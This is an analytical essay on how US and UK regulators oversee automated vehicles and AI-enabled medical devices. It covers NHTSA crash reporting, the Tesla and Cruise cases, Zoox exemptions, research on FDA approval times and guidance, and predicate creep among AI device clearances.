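In September 2016 the Department of Transportation published its first full policy on automated vehicles. The policy covered 15 areas, such as cybersecurity and what a car should do after a crash, and asked each company for a letter explaining how it dealt with them. The letters were voluntary, but companies had good reason to answer carefully. Mashaw and Harfst point out that the letters were to go to the agency's chief lawyer, who also oversaw defect investigations.

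Carmakers were more worried about the states, which had introduced more than 50 bills on automated vehicles in a few years. A federal standard overrides any different state standard on the same subject, but guidance doesn't. So the companies wanted NHTSA to set a national framework, although Toyota, for one, thought it was too soon for minimum performance requirements. The department also suggested that Congress might let NHTSA approve automated vehicles before sale. Miller, Beales and Perez objected that premarket approval could keep new companies out and delay technology that might prevent many crashes caused by human error.

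Congress did not create that power, and the department asked companies for less in its later policies. In 2017 it reduced the 15 areas to 12 and replaced the letters with self-assessments that companies could publish if they wished. In 2018 it announced that it would read "driver" to include an automated system, making the interpretation it had given Google general policy. The 2020 version mainly listed principles and federal programmes. A company could follow all of this guidance without showing anyone that its cars drove safely.

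NHTSA had more influence over companies that needed an exemption. In February 2020 it granted one to Nuro, the first for a vehicle designed to drive itself. Nuro's small electric robot carried groceries but no people, at up to 25 mph. NHTSA let the company build up to 5,000 over two years without mirrors or a standard windshield, and without fully complying with the rules on reversing cameras. It granted the exemption under a provision meant to help manufacturers develop low-emission vehicles. None of the waived requirements concerned how the robot drove, but NHTSA made reporting on its driving a condition of the exemption.

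### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA often did not hear about crashes soon enough to investigate them. Carmakers already sent it quarterly reports of some deaths and injuries, but these didn't identify which vehicles had automation. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency used its power to demand information, so it did not need notice and comment.

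NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a human must watch the road. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

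NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The last amendment made the largest cuts:

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital, or is hit while walking or cycling | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| A driver-assistance crash whose only serious result is that a vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| A minor crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, but not if damage is under $1,000 and another vehicle hit the automated one |
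| Nothing to report that month | A report confirming this | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that agency staff often didn't follow up for several days, so requiring reports within one day imposed a burden for little benefit. Duplicate reports of the same crash from several companies also caused confusion. NHTSA estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The agency sensibly revised the requirement after using it, though it now learns less about crashes involving driver assistance.

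A more basic limitation is that the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. A company that reports 40 crashes may be safer than one that reports four, if its cars drive far more. The reports can help NHTSA find a particular defect, but the agency can't use them alone to judge whether automated cars are safer than human drivers.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to be ready to take over at any moment. No federal standard specifies how a car should check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla mainly checked whether the driver's hands were moving the steering wheel slightly, and later added a camera inside the car.

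NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. Investigators also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

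The investigators also asked other carmakers about their systems. They concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that could be used in many places. The comparison gave NHTSA a rough measure of what was reasonable, which the statute didn't provide.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out a software update. The update would make warnings more prominent, add checks when a driver used automatic steering away from highways, and suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

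The defect finding therefore worked much like a design standard for driver attention, although it applied to only one company. NHTSA did not have to propose a rule, estimate its costs, answer public comments or have an objective test. Mashaw and Harfst recount that in 2013 the agency made its limits on distracting dashboard devices voluntary, partly because drivers differ too much for a repeatable test.

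Tesla had some warning. Courts had accepted in the 1970s that a part can be defective because of foreseeable misuse, and in a 2016 bulletin NHTSA applied this idea to partly automated cars whose drivers stop paying attention. But nobody had specified how long a driver could look away or how soon the car should respond.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had been in 20 more crashes that concerned investigators. Some of the changes took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse them. With a numerical standard, NHTSA could have tested whether an updated car passed. Instead, it had to gather crash evidence again, and other carmakers still could not tell exactly which checks would be enough.

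### Cruise and California's permits

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

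Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the department, Cruise showed it the video only up to the first stop, and officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the whole video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that the employees did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA and its update ten days later both left out the dragging.

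This was a serious weakness in a system that depends on companies' reports. The crash looked mostly like the human driver's fault to anyone who knew only about the first impact. But the dragging showed that the software could fail to recognise a person under the car, and that failure might happen again. Cruise kept its robotaxis on the road for more than three weeks after the crash.

California could act quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, and the state could suspend that permission without first proving a defect. A 2012 state law required the DMV to write rules for automated vehicles, and those rules require separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and offering cars for public use. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise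 had misrepresented safety information.

NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians a week before California suspended the company's permits. NHTSA could seek a recall, but it had not issued a permit that it could suspend. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations two days after California's suspension, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to a crash.

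Permits don't guarantee good decisions, though. In August 2023 another California agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had let Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire chief had complained that robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines. Permits are still useful because officials can withdraw them as soon as they learn they were wrong.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for filing incomplete reports, and to give the agency more information about its operations. In November the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid $500,000. Both sums were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

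### Exemptions and investigations since 2025

In January 2025, just before the change of administration, NHTSA proposed a national programme called AV STEP. Companies could volunteer to have outside experts assess their safety practices and to share data with the agency. In return, companies whose vehicles did not meet the standards could get exemptions through a new process.

The Trump administration announced a different framework that April. Its principles were to prioritise safety on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial use (Sedgwick, 2025). In the first two actions under the framework, NHTSA shortened the crash-reporting requirements and extended an exemption programme for imported automated vehicles to American ones (Mayer Brown, 2025).

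The main beneficiary so far has been Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox declared in 2022 that its vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated, and its inspectors reported several apparent violations in December 2024, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that it stop claiming compliance.

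On July 30, 2026, NHTSA let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. The agency waived parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers, after concluding that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. Zoox had given free rides to more than half a million people but still needed state and local approval to charge fares, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

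The most interesting condition requires Zoox to operate under Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA may update and expand as the software matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* suggests that this kind of continuing oversight is becoming the model for automated driving. The authorizations resemble California's staged permits, but they apply only to vehicles that need an exemption. NHTSA has no such authorization to withhold from Waymo, which has a much larger fleet than Zoox.

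NHTSA may soon lose this power over Zoox and similar companies as well. In June 2026 it proposed to let robotaxis operate without a brake pedal by changing the foot-control rule that had blocked Google ten years earlier. It is also updating its standards on mirrors, wipers and displays. Once these changes are complete, exemptions may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Without exemptions, NHTSA would lose the conditions it attaches to them.

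The obvious replacement is a standard for driving performance. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE to gather data for the first such standards. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the standards as a response to automated vehicles' mishaps. If the equipment rules change before the project ends, a robotaxi without manual controls could for a time need neither an exemption nor a driving test.

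Writing the driving test will be hard. NHTSA recognised in 2016 that a company could easily program a car to pass a fixed test without making it safe on real roads. The agency could vary the test, but then it might not give identical results each time, which the 1972 decision requires. NHTSA's chief counsel has suggested letting a small group of carmakers and other interested parties negotiate some safety rules, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *WCX* (2026). This might produce a workable test sooner, but carmakers would help write the test their own cars would have to pass.

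Until then, NHTSA has to decide which mistakes count as defects. In October 2025 it began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. Also in October, NHTSA began investigating nearly 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced assistance system, after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. In both cases investigators could compare the cars' behavior with fairly clear rules in traffic law.

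A crash in January 2026 was harder to judge. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. The car might have been below the speed limit and reacted faster than any human could, but a careful driver might have slowed down before seeing the child.

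### The UK's statutory test

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

The standard of a competent and careful driver is more demanding than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. It also gives officials a familiar starting point, because British courts already use it to judge careless driving.

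The act makes a named company responsible for each authorised vehicle's safety. The government can suspend an authorisation, as California can suspend a permit. It can be a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The United States also prosecuted Cruise for its false report, but under a general law on obstructing federal investigations.

Parliament left most of the details for later. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from 2026. It still has to decide how a company can show that its software matches a careful driver. Crash rates could provide evidence for common accidents, but deaths are so rare that a company might need to log hundreds of millions of miles to compare death rates reliably. Simulations can cover more situations, but only those someone has thought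 to include. Two careful drivers may also approach the same school at different speeds, so officials will have to choose which speeds count as careful.

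## Does accumulated guidance speed up oversight?

It helps to measure three speeds of oversight separately: how soon an agency first acts on a new technology, how soon a firm gets a decision about its own product, and how soon a binding rule exists. An agency can be fast by one measure and slow by another. NHTSA answered Google's questions about a car without a steering wheel in about three months, but more than ten years later it still has no test of how well such a car must drive. The FDA drafted a policy on software within about two years of the first Therac-25 accident but never finished it.

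Guidance should most directly speed up decisions about products, because a firm that knows what evidence officials want can collect it before applying. Nearly all the research on this concerns the FDA. Trading firms and carmakers can usually start using new software without prior approval, so there is no approval time to measure.

### The cost of going first

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ariel Dora Stern, 2017) compares the first product in each new category of high-risk medical device with the next one to enter it, using US approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first product spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies roughly 28 months, compared with 21 for the second. Earlier researchers had found the opposite for drugs, where the first product tends to have the advantage. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk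 device to market.

The time officials need to understand a new technology doesn't fully explain slow approvals, because some new categories contained familiar technology. The FDA had been approving implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, since the 1980s. From 1998 it put some modified models under a new product code, its label for a type of device. Those models still took longer to approve, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, although reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators. Stern found that, in general, approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and suggested there was "something more administrative in the delays", as quoted in The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy*.

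The FDA's difficulty was usually that it had no agreed way to judge the product. Officials weren't sure how to assess results from different kinds of study, and companies weren't sure which data to collect. Once the FDA published guidelines for a device, later applicants won approval faster. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes research whose early version covered guidance on nine types of device, and reports that approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The saving was 6.6 months for drug-coated stents and 2.8 months for heart valves.

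This is weaker evidence than the comparison of first and second products, because the FDA chose when to publish. It may have written guidance once its reviewers understood a device well, and they might then have become faster even without the guidance. The defibrillators are some evidence against that explanation, since long experience with them didn't remove the delay.

Small firms seem to avoid entering first. In the early version of the paper, Stern (2014) found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers. This fits the theory that unclear requirements keep small firms out, since a seven-month wait is harder for a company with little cash. Small firms may also stay away because the first clinical trials in a new field are expensive, which better guidance would only partly fix.

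The biggest limitation is that Stern could study only products that the FDA eventually approved. Suppose ten companies apply with new kinds of device and four give up after three years. The average for the other six would understate how long companies waited. If the FDA had refused those four within a few months, the average would overstate the wait. In a discussion hosted by IGERT, a US graduate research programme, Stern said that the result applies only to devices that win approval and stay on the market. The comparison also leaves out companies that never applied, and it can't show whether the faster decisions were as good as the slower ones.

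Newer figures for AI devices suggest that the first device of a type still takes longer to authorize. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives median times for 2024 of 151 days through the 510(k) route and 372 days through De Novo, the route for new types of device. The difference, about 7.3 months, is almost exactly what Stern found for a different group of devices. But missing guidance doesn't account for all of it, because De Novo applicants usually have to supply more evidence of their own.

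### How much testing is worth the wait?

Some delay produces useful evidence. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to work out how much delay was worthwhile for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Between 2004 and 2013, US companies had to show that a new stent was safe and effective, often through a large randomised trial. European certifiers checked only safety.

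European doctors therefore had 39 stents to choose from on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and they got stents sold in both markets ten months before American doctors did. But they knew much less about the stents. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents approved by the FDA, with 1,313 patients on average. For stents sold only in Europe, the figures were 20% and 280 patients.

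To see whether doctors learned anything from the extra trials, Grennan and Town looked at European hospitals, which were already using some stents while American trials of them were still running. Use of these stents increased and became steadier over time, as it would if doctors were learning from the trials. Use of stents that were not in American trials did neither, although doctors had been about equally uncertain about both groups at the start. Doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

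Grennan and Town then built a model of the stent market to weigh better information against later access and higher costs. The best policy in the model required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, a length statistically indistinguishable from the FDA's requirement. Europe could have raised the total benefit to patients and companies by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing.

This is consistent with Stern. A company that spends 16 months on a trial produces evidence for every doctor who might use its stent, while one that spends seven months finding out what to submit may produce nothing useful to anyone else. Good guidance can reduce the time companies spend finding out what to submit without shortening trials. The stent result also covers only one product, tests only the value of proving effectiveness, and depends on doctors who follow trial results closely, which patients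 choosing a therapy app probably don't do.

The model also gives some support to pilots such as TEMPO, in which companies sell devices first and collect data afterwards. If monitoring after sale were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%. That is an extreme case, and monitoring in European hospitals fell far short of it.

### Moving a device to a lighter class

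An agency can also use what it has learned to reduce its requirements. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower risk class once it thinks it understands the dangers. Rogers (2025) examined two groups of these changes in *Regulating the Innovators*. In the first, the FDA acted on its own initiative to move 12 device types from Class III, which normally requires full approval, to Class II. In the second, it moved a larger group from Class II to Class I, where most makers need no review before sale.

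The FDA doesn't choose which device types to reclassify at random, so Rogers compared the reclassified types with three other groups: types that the FDA reclassified only later, devices for similar illnesses, and types with similar numbers of patents or injuries beforehand. Before the changes, the reclassified types followed much the same trends as the third group, which Rogers prefers.

| Change relative to similar devices | Class III to II | Class II to I |
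|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up by at least 140% | Up by 62%, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| New firms per year | Up by 600% in FDA applications | Up by 72% in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down by 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down by 61% to 71% |

The 600% rise in new firms starts from a low base, going from about one firm every ten years to seven firms every ten years. The size of the price drop depends on how Rogers matched devices to medical procedures. The main estimate used a language model's matches, and with human experts' matches the drop was less than half as large. Still, the least experienced firms increased their applications far more than experienced ones did, which fits what Stern found about small firms.

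Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries mainly to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by arguing that they had followed federal requirements. They lost much of this defence when their products moved to Class I, so injuring a patient became more expensive. Injuries fell more for devices made by large firms, which can't escape a judgment as easily by going bankrupt. Reclassification had no detectable effect on safety in a later group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence. If Rogers is right, lighter review was safe partly because the courts replaced some of the regulator's oversight.

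Moving devices to a lower class was also safer for older technology. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to II stops increasing the share of serious injuries once a type of device is about 30 years old, and a move from Class II to I after about 63 years. The first figure is very rough because it rests on only a dozen main cases. But it suggests that an agency shouldn't expect a few years of experience with a new technology to justify much lighter review.

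Agencies can be slow to act even when the evidence is good enough. The FDA decided internally to put daily-wear soft contact lenses in a lighter regulatory class, then took about a decade to announce the decision.

### The Breakthrough Devices Program

A faster alternative is to guide companies with promising products individually. The FDA does this through its Breakthrough Devices Program, which *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* (Johnson, 2026) describes in detail. A company in the programme gets quicker answers, access to senior officials and priority review. It can agree with the FDA on its clinical study design in advance and sometimes collect part of its data after the product goes on sale.

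The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program grew out of a 1994 memorandum on expedited review, which the agency issued without clear authority from Congress. Congress wrote the idea into law for full approvals in 1997, but the FDA kept applying it to the two other routes to market. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the present programme and gave the practice a firm legal basis for all three routes, 22 years after the memorandum. By June 2025 the FDA had designated 1,176 devices and authorised 160 of them.

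*Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices* gives average decision times for 2018 to 2024:

| Route | Breakthrough devices | Other devices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 230 days | 399 days | 169 days faster |
| De Novo | 262 days | 338 days | 76 days faster |
| 510(k) | 152 days | 150 days | 2 days slower |

This is roughly consistent with personal advice mattering most where no template exists, since a 510(k) applicant already has an older product to copy. But the FDA picks the devices and may ask for less evidence before sale, so the difference can't all be attributed to the advice. The figures also leave out the time companies spend getting into the programme. Johnson cites reports that some companies withdrew finished applications to apply for the designation first, apparently because it attracts investors and may lead to earlier Medicare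 payment.

Other companies learn little from this advice. The FDA doesn't publish a list of the devices it has designated or its reasons for designating them, so the next applicant has to ask again. In Stern's study, by contrast, published guidelines helped every later entrant.

Johnson's main worry is safety. At least one breakthrough device has had a recall of the most serious kind, and an earlier study found that devices approved after priority review were recalled more often and sooner than others. The numbers are too small to settle how risky the programme is. But in 2008 the Supreme Court barred many state lawsuits over devices with full approval, and the programme saves the most time on those devices. If lawsuits improve safety as much as Rogers thinks, the FDA is speeding up review most where injured patients are least able to sue. Johnson argues for relaxing the bar on lawsuits,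 or at least for closer supervision during and after review.

### From the first warning to a binding rule

Faster decisions for individual firms don't necessarily bring a general rule sooner. The table below compares the three industries, counting the first widely noticed accident as the warning.

| | Medical software | Algorithmic trading | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | First Therac-25 overdose, 1985 | Flash crash, May 2010 | Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, May 2016 |
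| First informal action | Draft software policy, 1987 | Pilot of trading pauses, June 2010 | Preliminary policy statement, 2013 |
| First binding rule aimed at the technology | Lighter class for programs that handle device data, 2011 | Market Access Rule, November 2010 | Crash-protection rules for cars without manual controls, 2022 |
| Warning to informal action | 2 years | 1 month | Acted 3 years before |
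| Warning to binding rule | 26 years | 6 months | 6 years |

These gaps depend a good deal on which rules one counts. A 1996 rule on manufacturing quality already required device makers to validate their software, though it covered devices of every kind. Neither the FDA's 2011 rule nor NHTSA's 2022 rule requires testing whether software makes good decisions. The FDA has since required such tests for particular types, such as eye-screening software.

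NHTSA acted early, publishing its first policy before anyone had died in an automated car, but it still took much longer than the SEC to issue a rule. Three cases can't show that guidance causes delay, especially as the FDA and NHTSA probably had harder problems to solve, but they do suggest that guidance won't turn into a rule by itself.

The SEC was fast partly because it had already proposed the Market Access Rule before the crash. Its legal task was also easier, because it could make brokers responsible for stopping bad orders without defining a good algorithm. NHTSA, by contrast, needs an objective test of careful driving before it can set a standard.

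Regulators also got evidence faster in trading than in medical software or cars. Exchanges record every order, and a faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning. Injuries from medical software can be mistaken for effects of the patient's illness, and fatal car crashes are too rare to provide evidence quickly.

But the SEC traded detail for speed. Brokers had a binding rule within six months of the flash crash, but learned little about what the rule required until the Knight Capital order three years later. The CFTC wanted more detail from the start, and spent almost seven years on Regulation AT before withdrawing it.

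## Does case-by-case oversight treat like cases alike?

Companies that make similar products expect an agency to treat them similarly. A written rule makes equal treatment fairly easy to check, because anyone can compare a decision with the text. When an agency decides case by case, a company has to compare its treatment with earlier decisions, which may be confidential, out of date or about a rather different product.

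An agency is inconsistent between firms if it demands a clinical trial from one company but not from a competitor with a similar product. It is inconsistent over time if it demands a trial this year for a product it would have cleared without one last year. Two agencies can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, if the same faulty program trades both shares and futures, the SEC looks mainly at the broker's controls and the CFTC mainly at the exchange's. Differences between agencies often come from their statutes, so officials have much less control over them than over their own agency's consistency.

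### When is a change of course learning?

An agency that learns from its cases has to be somewhat inconsistent over time, because it will judge later products by a better test than earlier ones. A change looks like learning if officials can say what they have found out since the earlier decision, if the finding supports the new approach, and if they apply that approach to every firm in the same position. It looks arbitrary if only the applicant or the decision-maker has changed.

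By this standard, the SEC was learning when it used the results of its first trading pauses to design a better system, and so was NHTSA when it gave companies longer to report crashes after seeing how its staff used the early reports.

The FDA's handling of Menaflex, a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage, was much closer to arbitrary. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010), a critique from the consumer group Public Citizen, describes how the maker, ReGen, ran a two-year randomised trial that showed no benefit on any of its three main measures. ReGen then argued that the implant was equivalent to surgical mesh, such as the mesh used in hernia repair, so the trial result shouldn't decide the matter. The FDA rejected this argument twice, accepted it in December 2008, and published a report criticising its own decision the following year. Members of Congress had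 pressed ReGen's case, senior officials had become unusually involved, and the FDA had replaced several members of the expert committee that advised on the product, none of which was new evidence about the implant.

Many changes are harder to classify. Under an open-ended standard, regulators must judge how much risk is acceptable, and new leaders may honestly reach a different judgment from the same evidence. The CFTC replaced Regulation AT with three general principles partly for this reason. Such a change seems legitimate if the agency says its priorities have changed and doesn't pretend to have new facts.

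The FDA's reversals on software that gives doctors a single recommendation are harder to defend. Congress had not changed the criteria, and researchers had known about automation bias for decades when the FDA tightened its policy in 2022. A company that abandoned such a product that year could have seen a competitor launch one in 2026 without FDA review.

### Why do firms follow guidance that doesn't bind them?

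Guidance should make an agency treat firms more consistently if officials and firms follow it, though officially they don't have to. To find out what happens in practice, Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations in eight fields of regulation. He found that firms often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that the pressure varies a great deal and depends mostly on how Congress designed the regulatory scheme.

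The need for approval before selling a product is one of the main pressures on firms to follow guidance. A device company that thinks the FDA's guidance recommends the wrong kind of study will often run it anyway, because it can't sell the device while it argues. Firms that deal with the same officials year after year have another reason to comply, since they will need those officials' goodwill again. Some employees may also favour following guidance, especially compliance staff, whose job is to keep the firm out of trouble.

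A firm that needs no approval and rarely deals with the agency still has to consider the risk of an enforcement case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that following a piece of guidance would cost $200,000. If the firm ignores it, there is a 20% chance that inspectors will notice and bring a case. Defending the case would cost $500,000 whatever the result, and the firm would have an even chance of losing and paying a $2 million penalty. The expected cost of ignoring the guidance is

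0.2 × ($500,000 + 0.5 × $2,000,000) = $300,000.

The firm should therefore comply even if it thinks the agency is as likely to be wrong as right. If the chance of detection were only 5%, the expected cost would fall to $75,000, and the firm would do better to ignore the guidance.

Parrillo's examples of weak pressure to follow guidance include smaller employers under workplace safety rules, companies under the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules, and lenders other than banks. His factors suggest that the FDA's guidance on medical software should carry more weight than guidance on trading algorithms or automated cars, which companies can use without prior approval. But large brokers and carmakers deal with their regulators constantly, so they can hardly ignore the guidance.

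### Why do officials find it hard to make exceptions?

Officials who follow guidance rigidly may treat an unusual product just like an ordinary one, which also violates the principle of treating like cases alike. They are supposed to listen when a firm proposes a different approach. Parrillo found that some agencies are open to such proposals and others aren't, but that inflexible officials are seldom trying to impose a rule without going through rulemaking.

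Regulators often respond to reasonable demands for consistency. If the FDA excused one company from a study, competitors that had already paid for theirs would complain. Campaign groups, journalists and members of Congress might suspect favouritism. Officials also worry that one exception will lead to many similar requests.

Making an exception takes work. Someone has to evaluate the firm's alternative, get approval from a senior official, record the decision and tell colleagues. Saying no is much quicker. The firm could appeal, but it may fear annoying the reviewer who will handle its next application, and managers have reasons to back their own staff. Some of the people who apply guidance and binding rules also don't find the difference between them intuitive.

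Parrillo's preferred solution is "principled flexibility". An official who departs from guidance explains why in writing, and the agency then offers the same departure to every firm in a similar position. Sabel and Simon recommend a similar practice of reporting departures. Principled flexibility should make an agency more flexible and more consistent. But it requires staff time, access to senior officials and some training, so an agency with a small budget may find rigid guidance cheaper.

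These interviews are better evidence of why people behave as they do than of how often they do so. Agency contacts also helped choose the officials Parrillo interviewed. Officials chosen this way are unlikely to admit to coercing firms, so the finding of good faith is probably less reliable than the others.

Guidance also helps managers control their staff. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study in the Yale Law Journal, examines three US agencies, which deal with employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. It draws on staff manuals, court papers and interviews with insiders. Officials at all three thought that guidance must be able to bind front-line staff. Otherwise, two immigration officers could reach opposite decisions on identical applications.

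Some courts have held that guidance can't bind even junior officials. A more workable arrangement is to have front-line staff follow the guidance and let a supervisor depart from it. Firms then get consistent treatment in ordinary cases and a way to argue that their case is different. This works only if firms can reach the supervisor. It also suits agencies with thousands of similar cases better than it suits an FDA team reviewing the first product of its kind, because that team may have no guidance to follow.

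### Does precedent store what an agency has learned?

When there is no guidance, earlier approvals might help regulators treat like cases alike. AI medical devices are a good test of this because the FDA clears nearly all of them through the 510(k) route, which compares each new device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

After a few comparisons, a newly cleared product can be very different from the first. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. In 2005 it accepted that system as the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. In 2008 it accepted the autoimmune software as the predicate for a test that identifies where in the body a tumour started. Hines and colleagues point out that the justification each time was simply that both products used a computer program to compare samples with a database. Lefkovich and Rothenberg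 call this predicate creep in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023).

The same thing has happened with AI. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced one chain that began in 2017 with QuantX, a program that helps radiologists judge whether something in a breast image is cancer. In 2019 the FDA cleared Koios DS for Breast, which does a similar job with ultrasound images. In December 2020 it cleared EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease in heart ultrasounds, with Koios as the predicate. The FDA's record, reproduced in Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro*, still places the heart program in the category for "lesions suspicious of cancer".

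Part of the comparison between EchoGo Pro and Koios makes little sense because it sets accuracy scores for different diseases against each other. EchoGo Pro's maker set out to beat Koios, its predicate, on a common measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. EchoGo Pro scored 0.927 and Koios had scored 0.882. One disease may be easier to recognise than the other, so a heart program could be mediocre compared with other heart programs and still outscore a good breast program.

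However, the maker also compared doctors' readings of heart scans with and without EchoGo Pro. With the software, their average score rose by 0.054 and they agreed with one another more often. This is direct evidence about EchoGo Pro and doesn't depend on breast cancer. The company had to provide it because the category's special controls require a test of whether the software improves doctors' performance.

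Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the FDA assesses neural networks with billions of parameters through routes designed for catheters and leg braces, and that the regulation no longer fits the product. The case of EchoGo Pro suggests that this is only partly right, because the route was old but the FDA had attached a sensible modern test to the category. That test remained useful even after the comparison had shifted to a different organ. UpDoc, the insulin app, entered through a category for lung-function calculators that has no such detailed controls. The usefulness of a precedent may therefore depend less on how similar the products are than on what the FDA required when it created the category.

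### How common is drift?

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, The Lancet Digital Health, 2023) examined the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In chains of radiology devices, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

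The pattern was much the same in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* identifies 141 different predicates for that year's AI clearances, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that rate, a chain of predicates would gain four or five links in a decade. Only 14 of the predicates supported more than one clearance that year, which suggests that companies aren't converging on a few well-understood precedents.

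Youssef and colleagues found less drift in some groups than in others. They traced 98 programs that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease:

- **Triage:** 67 programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue all descended from the stroke program that began the category in 2018. The study found no mismatch of function.
- **Detection:** six programs that mark possible abnormalities descended from one older product, again without a mismatch.
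- **Diagnosis:** 25 programs that help doctors judge what an abnormality is descended from QuantX or from OsteoDetect, which finds bone fractures. Several had changed purpose. For example, a breast cancer program used OsteoDetect as its predicate, and then became the predicate for other breast cancer programs.

These results depend on what counts as the same function. Fewer than half of the triage programs look for problems in the brain, as the original stroke program did. The study treats the programs as consistent because they all sort scans by urgency, but sorting chest scans requires quite different evidence from sorting brain scans.

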